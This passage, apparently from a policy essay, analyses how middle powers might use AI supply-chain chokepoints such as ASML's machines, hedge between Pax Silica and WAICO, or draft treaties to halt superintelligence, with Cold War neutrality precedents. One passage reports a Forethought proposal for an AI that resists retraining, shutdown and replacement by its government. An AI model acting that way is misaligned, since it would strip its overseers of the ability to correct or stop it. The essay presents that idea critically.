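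Any estimate of how long the United States would need to replace ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix is guesswork, because American companies have never had to do it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) says the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay AI programmes, but expects the superpowers to build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". That seems too quick for lithography. TSMC's Arizona factories make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but they use the same ASML lithography machines.

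Suppliers that withhold inputs also lose business for good, so they can expect to use a chokepoint with full force only once. When Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

### The Dutch case, 2019 to 2026

American officials began pressing the Netherlands in 2018, and in 2019 The Hague blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. In 2023 the Dutch government also required licences for ASML's better DUV machines. That October the United States restricted two older DUV models on its own authority, arguing that they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments at once. In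 September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of both models but kept Washington's policy, copying the wording of the American rules, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters.

The present dispute began on 2 April 2026, when Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the MATCH Act. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the Commerce Department could apply American law to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end servicing of machines already in China, where more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

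The Dutch government has resisted this bill more openly than the earlier demands. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied Congress in June and told Bloomberg that controls must be voluntary, in an interview carried in The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. By November the government had formally rejected the bill's reach beyond American borders. Sjoerdsma is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and has raised possible countermeasures if it passes, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but it cites Reuters for this. Sjoerdsma also complains that Washington demands restraint from its allies while letting American companies sell advanced AI chips to China.

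Decrees China adopted in 2026 allow it to severely punish a foreign firm for backing out of a contract because another country's sanctions require it, according to IO+. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could not obey American law without breaking Chinese law.

The Netherlands has the most complete monopoly in the AI supply chain, and for seven years it has used that monopoly to help one side. Its resistance in 2026 does not change this, because it is resisting a demand to stop selling. If it succeeds, Chinese factories will keep their maintenance contracts and make more AI chips than they otherwise would. China may feel somewhat less encircled as a result, but only that reassurance could slow the race, since the supply of chips would go up.

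### Against both sides, or only for one

No government appears to have cut off an AI input to both the United States and China in order to slow them. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply, but China was acting against its rival. Japan's 2019 export restrictions came out of a dispute with South Korea.

One precedent for withholding inputs from every side is the US arms embargo of the 1930s. The Neutrality Act of 1935 provided for a ban on arms sales to every country at war, and President Franklin Roosevelt applied it that October to both Italy and Ethiopia. Ethiopia, which had almost no arms industry, lost a possible supplier, while Italy made its own weapons and kept buying American oil, which the ban did not cover. Congress repealed the embargo in November 1939, largely because the embargo favoured Germany over Britain and France.

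A Dutch refusal to supply either side today would have the same flaw. China has never received an EUV machine, so it would lose nothing from a general halt to EUV sales. The halt would hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and through them the American companies that buy their chips. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, slowing only the leader shortens its lead and leaves it less room for precautions. To slow both sides about equally, the Netherlands would have to stop EUV deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea and DUV maintenance in China at the same time, which would anger all of ASML's large customers.

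Taiwan is even less likely to try. Many Taiwanese regard their chip factories as a "silicon shield" because they think the world will defend an island whose chips it needs, and an embargo would hurt the countries they expect to defend them. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated the 2022 American chip controls with language models in the roles of 13 governments, companies and groups of states, including the toolmaking countries, Taiwan and India. The simulated players formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members, and the swing states joined the Western side. This is weak evidence, because language models trained on the historical record will tend to repeat it, but it agrees with what the real governments have done.

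### A middle-power agreement to prevent superintelligence

A coalition makes sense because a single supplier is easy to bully or replace. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes the alternative as a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins the race. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If a government gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, the wager would have about a 24% chance of success. These numbers are only illustrative, but even a government that is optimistic about each step should be uneasy about the combined odds.

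The same team has since drafted a binding agreement through which middle powers could try to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would accept inspection of their own AI work and then press outsiders to do the same. The draft leaves the inspection rules to a separate framework, for which the team suggests Articles IV to IX of the treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The main difference is that MIRI envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, while the middle-power agreement is meant to work before either country has agreed to anything.

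Members would first restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services. The import ban matters because it would threaten the revenue of American and Chinese AI companies, on top of the threat to their supplies. Penalties would then rise as an outsider passed agreed thresholds of dangerous research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. An outsider would know in advance how much each step would harm it, and because all members would act at the same time, it could not aim its retaliation at a single country.

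Force is at the top of the scale. The draft treats the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would entitle members to act in self-defence before any system was finished. This is the draft's weakest legal claim. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers who accept earlier action usually require a threat that leaves no time for other means. Training a model is hard to fit into either standard. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Treaty members can agree among themselves on a new reading of self-defence, but they cannot impose it on outsiders, and the most likely targets have vetoes in the Council.

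*Article XII*, a draft treaty clause from If Anyone Builds It, is a more cautious version. It would authorise necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions" against both parties and non-parties, but only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, states would first have to try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The clause does not depend on calling research an attack, but strikes on a non-party would face the same legal objection.

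### Which groupings would qualify

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, members would not have to face the consequences of confronting a superpower. The approximate shares below are based on International Monetary Fund estimates of 2025 output at market exchange rates and United Nations population estimates for the same year. "Rich democracies" means the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia.

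| Grouping | Share of GDP | Share of population | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| Rich democracies | 30% | 9% | No |
| Rich democracies and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Rich democracies, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |
| Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 11% | 4% | No |

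The rich democracies easily pass the GDP test but have less than half the population they need. If the United States joined, their share of world population would rise to only about 13%, which is still too low. India's joining would close the gap even without the United States. The rich democracies' share of GDP falls to about 23% when measured by purchasing power, but that is still enough to pass.

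A coalition could qualify without India or China, but the rich democracies would then need at least four of the most populous developing countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Three of those four have joined WAICO. The simplest qualifying coalition would be the European Union and India, but both have signed up to Pax Silica, so the American group's own partners would be threatening the United States with an embargo. That coalition would also have little margin, because it would fall below 20% of GDP if France stayed out.

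The thresholds do not measure control of chip production. A coalition of the European Union and India would control lithography but neither Taiwan's factories nor Korea's memory. The five states that hold the main chokepoints fall far short of both thresholds, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state that could sign a treaty. An effective coalition would need India for its population and East Asia for its factories, and the governments involved have very different reasons to join or refuse.

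### Would the coalition hold?

The United States could press members one at a time, as it did with the Netherlands. The Dutch were wealthy and had a complete monopoly, but they gave way on EUV, and then on DUV, to a government they relied on for defence. Both superpowers put this kind of pressure on neutrals during the Cold War. The drafters concede that their first version does not deal with the problem. They suggest heavy penalties for defecting members, and argue that a government would be hard to bribe if it truly believed that even the best outcome of the race would leave its state at the mercy of a foreign power. Very few governments have shown that they believe this. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), considers smaller nations already dangerously dependent on the United States and China, and expects AI to increase that dependence.

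Another objection is that no penalty would be large enough. If leaders in Washington or Beijing think that superintelligence is two to five years away and will give its first owner a decisive advantage, they may accept almost any economic loss for a chance at it. A government races as long as the chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning exceeds the cost. If it considers the value practically unlimited, general sanctions won't deter it. Withholding chips and maintenance instead lowers its chance of winning within a given time. Against a determined racer, the coalition's supply of machines would therefore matter more than its share of world trade.

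If superintelligence is three years away, a rival that needs ten years to replace ASML cannot do so in time, but the chips already in its data centres may be enough to finish the work. An embargo therefore has most effect when superintelligence is too far off to reach with existing chips, yet too close for a rival to build its own supply chain first. Nobody knows whether this is the case now. The drafters accept that an early agreement could rely on diplomacy and trade, while a late one would need harsher measures. They hope that economic pressure would at least allow time for military deterrence.

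Katzke and Futerman would dispute the premise, because they see the dangers of racing as a reason for both rivals to hold back. Their argument helps the coalition if both superpowers accept it, and the draft agreement describes how that might happen. As more states joined, staying outside would do a superpower more harm, and either one could badly hurt the other by joining first and leaving it isolated from everyone else. But this requires each superpower to see the coalition as something it could use against its rival. Early on, both are more likely to see it as an obstacle and to work together against it.

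The members would also want different things. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* urges middle powers to seek safety cooperation with both sides, but accepts that old alliances and mistrust of Beijing will align Western states with Silicon Valley first. South Korea and Taiwan supply the AI boom and would lose income from a halt. India wants AI for its own development. A European government might join because it fears human extinction, and an Asian one because it fears American dominance. The Asian government would have less reason to stay if Washington offered it good terms.

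According to MIRI, a halt can work without some countries if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition that includes the United States would nearly meet that condition already. A coalition of middle powers alone would lack the chip designers and the largest cloud companies, so its members would have to stay united under more pressure and with fewer resources.

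### Deterrence shared among many states

A related proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would give states the power to halt frontier AI work, a stronger measure than refusing to sell inputs. Most of the computing power used for frontier AI would move into a few secure facilities under an international organisation, with fast decision-making modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952. The organisation and every participating state could monitor work there and stop it if it crossed agreed limits. The means would range from a shared off-switch to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state. Spreading the power to stop the work is meant to prevent the organisation from becoming tyrannical.

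On this view, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union could start by forming an open coalition and announcing deliberately somewhat vague thresholds for intervention. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* casts doubt on that approach when it relies on nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat cannot be scaled to match small violations, and a vague limit invites the other side to test it. If every participant had a veto, one government could also halt work for commercial or political reasons while claiming to act for safety.

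The proposal is more pessimistic than the draft treaty about using chips as leverage. It estimates that better algorithms let the same hardware do roughly ten times as much each year, and it expects Chinese self-reliance to erode foreign control over supplies. If the yearly gain is even half that large, an embargo that only freezes the number of chips would slow AI progress much less than it slows chip sales. This supports controlling existing chips, which only states with access to American and Chinese data centres could do.

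### Selling cooperation instead

Most advice to middle powers is to keep supplying inputs. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these states can compete, and even lead, in bringing frontier AI into their governments and economies. Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI. Their plan does not require middle powers to confront Washington. It also does nothing to slow the race, which the extra customers would help fund.

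Leicht still preferred integration into the American supply chain when Tom Reed interviewed him in June 2026. He argued that middle powers should own bottlenecks and offer sites for data centres in exchange for access to the models. Chatham House similarly advises them to become indispensable in one segment of the chain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes adding joint public purchasing, both within Pax Silica and alongside it, so that firms outside the two superpowers have reliable customers.

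But Leicht had come to think that all of this was a hedge, and that middle powers could be certain of protection from an American cutoff only if they had a frontier model of their own. He estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus some $100 billion for every six months of delay. Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford it, since $125 billion a year is about 0.35% of their combined output. Supply is a harder problem than money, because the project would need around three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, and at first American coding tools too, and Washington could withhold both. It could also retaliate with tariffs or by cutting intelligence cooperation. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. If it did, the race would gain another competitor, possibly close behind the leaders.

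Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, proposes a tougher bargain, in which middle powers help the United States beat China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. To hold the United States to the deal, Forethought says, they should keep a credible option of selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy the machines in American data centres if the United States broke its word. Forethought says they should also press for superintelligence to be designed to refuse any order to overpower them.

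Forethought acknowledges that an AI that reliably refused such orders would have to resist retraining, shutdown and replacement by the American government, which amounts to a permanent transfer of power to a machine. Foreign inspectors would have to judge whether anyone could ever overpower it, which is more like predicting the winner of a civil war than testing software. Forethought also lists the risks that stronger middle powers would intensify competition and that alerting them to superintelligence might make it arrive sooner.

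If it works, the bargain would protect the middle powers well, but it would probably make the race worse. Their factories would speed up the American programme for as long as Washington kept its promise, and their threat to switch sides would give Beijing a reason to bid for them. The bargain also conflicts with the treaty to prevent superintelligence, because South Korea cannot promise its memory chips to American laboratories in exchange for access and also withhold them to make those laboratories stop.

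## Bargaining with both blocs: what states in between have won

Few of the states between the two blocs control a chokepoint, but many have something both sides want, such as electricity, minerals, customers or a vote. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls them "swing countries" in an Associated Press report carried by Business Standard in October 2026. He thinks their power comes largely from Beijing's need to recruit third countries into a coalition, since Washington already has a network of allies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats hedging, or using AI from several countries, as insurance against instability. A state with two suppliers can also play them off against each other for a better price.

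### How a second offer raises the price

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash worked out the standard way to divide the gains from a deal. If two parties bargain equally well, each gets its fallback, meaning what it could have had without the deal, and they split the rest evenly.

Suppose an American data centre deal is worth 10, to be split between the United States and the host state. If the host has no other offer, its fallback is 0 and each side gets 5. If China offers the host a rival project worth 6, the host won't accept less than 6 from the United States. The two sides split the remaining 4 evenly, so the host takes the American deal and gets 8, which is 3 more than it would have got without the Chinese offer.

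| Situation | Host gets | United States gets |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese offer | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese offer of 6, host must choose | 8 | 2 |
| The same, but Washington could gain 2 by building elsewhere | 7 | 3 |
| Chinese offer of 6, host may take both | 11 | 5 |
| Exclusive deal comes up for renewal after the Chinese offer has lapsed | 5 | 5 |
| Host must choose, and keeping China out is worth 8 to Washington | 12 | 6 |

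A host that may take both offers does well for a different reason, which is that it gets 5 from the American deal on top of China's 6. Because it gets the 6 whatever happens, it can no longer use the Chinese project as a threat against Washington.

An exclusivity rule, which makes the host give up deals with the other bloc, cuts the host's share from 11 to 8 when it signs. Once the Chinese offer has lapsed, the host has no fallback, and its share drops to 5 at the next negotiation. A careful government would therefore ask for its chips and money in advance.

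Exclusivity is expensive for Washington too, at least at first, because Washington must compensate the host for giving up the Chinese deal. It is worth paying for only if Washington expects to recover the cost later or puts a high value on keeping China out. If keeping China out is worth 8, the exclusive deal is worth 18 in all, and both Washington and the host do better than if the host took both offers. The extra 8 comes from Washington's fear of China, so states that bargain in this way earn most when the race is tense, and a truce between Washington and Beijing would lower their price.

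### Kazakhstan's two signatures

Kazakhstan has balanced larger powers against each other since independence. The Belfer Center (2026), a Harvard research institute, calls Kazakhstan's current policy "double-hedging" because it leans toward China as a hedge against Russia, and toward Turkey, the European Union, the United States and others as a hedge against both. In June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. Three weeks later, on 16 July, he signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai.

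*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, found no state other than Kazakhstan in both Pax Silica and WAICO as of October. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also names Qatar, a Pax Silica member, among WAICO's founders, but Qatar is not on the fuller list of the 29 signers.

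Kazakhstan's biggest gain so far is a data centre complex planned for Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the state-owned telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's announcement, *Data Center Valley*, gives planned figures of $10 billion in investment, 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips and at least $3 billion a year in exports.

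Much of that is still a plan. The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* describes the $10 billion as a potential total across several agreements. The first phase, of about $5 billion, is firmer, and Kazakhtelecom is contributing $1 billion to it. Nvidia's role is to supply chips, not finance. RUSI reports that by October construction had begun, the partners had signed a further initial agreement, and Madiyev planned to bring 186 megawatts into service in 2027.

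China has given Kazakhstan investment and standing. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment across the whole economy at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. CAPS Unlock (2026) records many memoranda between Chinese and Kazakh technology companies, including some between Huawei and Kazakhtelecom, which is Firebird's partner. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping and spoke second, ahead of the UN Secretary-General. Kazakhstan has also proposed hosting WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office.

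Hedging probably explains only part of these gains. The Firebird agreements appear to have come about two weeks before Kazakhstan signed Pax Silica and more than a month before it joined WAICO. No Chinese company is known to have bid for the Ekibastuz project, and China would be a weak fallback for chips because Chinese chips are scarce. Kazakhstan also depends on American export licences. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for a licence.

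There is no public evidence that Kazakhstan asked either power to slow down. The American statement it signed alongside Pax Silica covers innovation-friendly regulation, research and infrastructure, and private investment, according to Newsfile's press release *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Tokayev has called for more international cooperation against deepfakes, digital fraud and cyberattacks, but he does not seem to have made that cooperation a condition of either signature.

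### Indonesia, Singapore and Saudi Arabia

Indonesia has nickel and copper, which are needed for AI hardware and other technologies, and it has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, told reporters that Indonesia should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system". Indonesia has used its minerals as leverage before. After it banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, Chinese companies built more smelters there to keep their supply. It does not yet appear to have an AI deal on the scale of Kazakhstan's.

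Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, says it is considering joining WAICO, although it may already be a member. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is opening an office in Singapore. The country also acts as a go-between for the two powers. Dealing with both sides has brought it access and investment, but no total value for these gains has been published.

Saudi Arabia has signed neither declaration and gets AI technology from both sides. In September 2026 its AI company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model, which anyone can download and run. Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power. So far it has avoided choosing between the two sides, unlike the United Arab Emirates, where the leading AI company dropped Chinese suppliers to get American chips.

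The conditions in the Saudi deal bind the buyer. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met American security and reporting requirements. Such terms may keep chips from being diverted, but they don't limit what American laboratories build.

### India, from the summit to the assurance

India has more to bargain with than the others. Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, argues that the United States depends on India for its engineers, data and large market. India also has reason to keep Chinese suppliers available. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, notes that Indian firms may prefer cheap Chinese hardware and expects the government to keep hedging against any crippling dependence on the United States.

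In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit and persuaded both rivals to endorse the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments. Leading AI companies also made voluntary pledges to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that delegates discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that neither topic appeared in the official outcome.

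India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) points out that much of the money pledged was Indian. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. American companies pledged less, and had made some of their pledges earlier. Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion the year before, and Google had announced its $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, four months before India signed any agreement.

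On 20 February, during the summit, India signed Pax Silica and a bilateral AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States in the hope of secure access to chips. By signing, it gained a place among the "trusted partners" to whom Washington promises the full range of American AI technology, with no licensing requirement attached so far. A rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 had put India in a second tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before India signed.

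That promise came into doubt in June 2026, when Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after learning of a possible way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from other users, so it switched both models off worldwide. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, raised the matter with American officials at the Pax Silica summit later that month. According to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, they told him that Washington would not cut off access it had already granted. Krishnan said India would have to see how this worked in practice. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said publicly only that the two governments would keep talking.

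### Whether anyone has won restraint

The table lists what each state obtained, whether or not hedging was the reason. Restraint here means that a great power accepted a safety condition, a limit on military use or a slower deployment.

| State | Chips, money and access | Restraint by a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Data centre project of up to $10 billion with 100,000 Nvidia chips; $2.8 billion of Chinese investment in 2025; a founding seat in WAICO | None public |
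| Indonesia | A founding seat in WAICO | None public |
| Singapore | A place in Pax Silica's inner circle; an Anthropic office | None public |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia chips; a Chinese open model | None public |
| India | Trusted-partner status; a spoken assurance against cutoffs; American investment | Both rivals' endorsement of a non-binding declaration |

The only entry in the last column is weak. The United States and China both backed the New Delhi Declaration's call for secure and trustworthy AI. Their support may help later negotiators, but the declaration doesn't require either country to change anything. The companies' pledge to test in more languages is closer to a safety measure, but it is a voluntary commitment by firms rather than governments.

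The June suspension did restrict the use of frontier AI, but Washington imposed it for its own security reasons. Partners may have had some indirect influence. According to The National (2026), Helberg told reporters at the June summit that the United States was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not suffer attacks. Their safety was thus one American concern among others, but that doesn't mean they obtained this caution by bargaining.

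India pushed in the other direction, seeking assurance that Washington would not withdraw a model on which its public services had come to depend. Washington could meet this reasonable request by reviewing models more thoroughly before release, which Krishnan said the Americans were considering. But if officials discover a dangerous flaw after release, a promise never to cut off trusted partners would rule out the quickest remedy. ETV Bharat's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026) reports that Krishnan also said at the same summit that it was "not yet time" to regulate AI, though he added that India would not hesitate when the time came.

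Some of these governments may have won secret conditions, and WAICO had existed for only a few months by the autumn of 2026. But a government that had persuaded Washington or Beijing to accept a safety limit would have good reason to announce it, so the last column would probably be almost empty even if it included secret conditions.

The bargaining example suggests why. A state keeps the chips it wins, but it shares the benefit of a safer race with every other country. Suppose Washington would lose 3 units of value by accepting a safety condition, and each state would gain 0.5. A host bargaining alone would do better to ask for chips worth another 3 units, even if its government worried about AI. It would ask for restraint only if the danger to itself were very large or if it had little use for chips.

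### Customers for both sides

Hedging may also give the rivals more to compete for. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to promote exports of what his administration calls the American AI stack, from chips and servers to models and applications. Bhandari sees Pax Silica as the front end of this effort and believes it is partly meant to contain Chinese technology. China has given grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary.

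In Richardson's equations, a contested foreign market would raise g and h, the constants that represent each country's reasons to build apart from fear of the other. If both rise from 1 to 1.1, each rival's effort rises by 0.1 when neither reacts to the other. When they do react, each side also responds to the other's increase, so effort rises by 0.2 at a reaction strength of 0.5 and by 1 in the tense case of 0.9. The increase in g and h is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Much of this selling would also happen without any rivalry, since Nvidia would sell to Kazakhstan even if China did not exist.

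The connection is more direct at Ekibastuz. Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, said the computing power there would be sold to "some of the world's largest companies" and that Firebird already had service agreements with major global companies. If these customers include frontier developers, Kazakh coal will power their work while data centres face political opposition in the United States. The effect would be modest, because 100,000 chips are about 3% of the three million that Anton Leicht thinks a new frontier programme would need.

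The shortage of chips works against this effect. A chip used by a hospital in Almaty can't also train a model in California, so while supply is tight, exports for local use leave the laboratories with slightly less computing power. Chinese companies face the same choice. Bhandari explains that they have had to give up sales in markets such as India because American export controls leave them barely able to meet demand at home. Once chips are plentiful, foreign sales will take little computing power from the laboratories and bring them more money.

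States that hedge between the blocs can also build their own AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that, after the Anthropic suspension, Indian commentators called for a national AI fund of $5 billion a year and wider use of open models. Such a fund would be one twenty-fifth of what Leicht estimates a frontier programme costs each year. It would pay for independence in ordinary uses of AI but would hardly worry the leaders in the AI race.

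### What hedging may prevent

The best argument for hedging is that it could keep the two blocs' technology compatible. Haidar (2026), in *Experts*, suggests that states like Kazakhstan could make interoperability, transparency and trust as valuable as alignment with a bloc. A ministry that runs Chinese models on American chips needs the two to work together. If enough customers do the same, a supplier that makes its products incompatible loses business. Kazakhstan also has a seat in both groups and can object when either one's standards would shut out the other's products.

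*WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) adds that the two groups recruit from "different levels of the same supply chain". States that mine minerals and states that make chips need each other, so both groups have a reason to stay open.

Compatible standards could matter for the AI race even if nobody slows down now. Two closed blocs would know little about each other's systems and would tend to assume the worst. If their standards were compatible, the same safety test could run on American and Chinese models, and a future agreement between the rivals would be easier to check. None of this has happened yet, and compatible products aren't necessarily safe. But compatibility would still help, in a way that a table of concessions won by the autumn of 2026 would not show.

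Hedging could bring on the separation it is supposed to prevent. The Times of Central Asia reports that an American official wanted a clearer division between the two technology ecosystems, and the State Department has drafted a letter telling partners to choose between them. Kazakhstan, the state with the clearest claim to be a bridge, was one of the reasons for the draft, but it was still in Pax Silica in September.

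### An ASEAN policy of AI non-alignment

Phar Kim Beng, a Malaysian commentator, wants Southeast Asia to bargain as a region. In Phar, in *Asean must stay above the fray*, he urges Malaysia to lead the eleven members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, toward an "AI non-alignment doctrine". It would have five parts:

- knowledge of AI in governments, universities and industry, so that members can judge what they buy
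- awareness that foreign models carry their makers' views of the region
- transparency and audits for foreign AI infrastructure in the region, which would also have to comply with local law
- trusted regional datasets
- a diplomatic platform for AI within ASEAN's existing meetings

The precedent is ASEAN's 1971 declaration of a Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality, which Phar admits has been slow to develop. His main concern is "digital colonialism", and most of the doctrine is meant to give the region more control over the AI it uses. Only the audit requirement would place a condition on American and Chinese companies, and it would cover their data centres and services in Southeast Asia but not the laboratories where they train frontier models.

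A group of states could still ask for something that none of them would ask for alone. In the earlier example, Washington loses 3 by accepting a safety condition, and each state gains 0.5. Eleven states together would gain 5.5, which is more than the 3 in chips they would otherwise have to share. A united ASEAN would thus have a reason to use some of its bargaining power to seek restraint.

Keeping the members together would be difficult. In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri makes a similar case for India, France and Japan. He wants middle powers to pool their computing power and jointly threaten to switch technologies, but concedes that each would be tempted to make its own deal, as happened with American tariffs. ASEAN's members have already made different choices. Seven have signed WAICO, two Pax Silica, and only Thailand and Timor-Leste appear on neither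 list. ASEAN also decides by consensus, so either power would need to win over just one member to block a common demand.

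## How great powers make neutrality costly

A great power that wants a state on its side can offer it something, as both powers have done with Kazakhstan, or threaten to take away something it depends on. A threat often takes fewer resources, because the great power doesn't have to carry it out if the state gives in.

Great powers usually begin by attaching conditions, such as a licence or a promise not to resell, to machine tools, materials or chips that a neutral state relies on and whose supply they control. Companies tend to give way before their governments do. A company weighs its sales to the other side, often a small part of its business, against the loss of something it needs for all its production. Its government also has a reputation for impartiality to protect, so it may hold out longer. When the government does adjust, it prefers to do so quietly and keep calling itself neutral,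 which the great power can accept as long as the goods stop reaching the other side.

### Sweden's ball bearings

The United States introduced strict controls on exports to communist countries in 1948. At meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950, the United States and nearly all of NATO's European members set up a secret committee, which became known as CoCom, to keep strategic goods and technology from the Soviet bloc. Sweden and Switzerland were free to join, but both said membership would be incompatible with their neutrality.

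*No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) gives two reasons why their refusal worried CoCom's members. Both countries could make much of what CoCom withheld, and Czechoslovakia was already trying to buy embargoed goods through them. The refusal also threatened the committee's unity, because its European members did not want to lose sales to neutral competitors.

The Swedish company SKF was a leading maker of ball bearings, which go into almost every vehicle, aircraft engine and machine tool. In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States wanted limits on Swedish-made goods too, and began to restrict and delay sales of strategic materials to Sweden. It also pressured SKF directly, while the company and the Swedish government argued over which of them was responsible for observing the embargo.

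The Swedish government gave way in June 1951. Dag Hammarskjöld, then a state secretary in the cabinet and later UN Secretary-General, reached an unofficial agreement with the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth. Sweden gave assurances that it would not re-export American strategic goods and would avoid selling its own to socialist countries where possible. In return, Washington tolerated a small amount of bearing exports. The government told Swedish companies that turned down orders to hide the reason and blame a shortage of capacity or raw materials.

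The Swedish government gave its assurance on re-exports before the agreement on bearings, so companies did not simply move first. But SKF went further than the government had to, and further than its competitors inside CoCom. Polish buyers who could not get bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries, and concluded that the Swedes were "more Catholic than the Pope". As an outsider, Sweden had to keep proving that it could be trusted. Denmark, a CoCom member, could defend its trade from within the committee and seems to have kept more freedom in practice.

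The share of Sweden's exports going to the Soviet Union, East Germany and Poland fell from 7.5% in 1950 to 4.9% in 1953. The embargo probably explains only part of this, because trade between East and West was shrinking generally.

### Switzerland's gentlemen's agreement

As a compromise, Switzerland introduced import and re-export controls and promised to keep its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at the "normal level" of 1949–1950, so that Swiss companies would not profit from orders that CoCom countries had to refuse. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods. British diplomats called the tactic high-handed.

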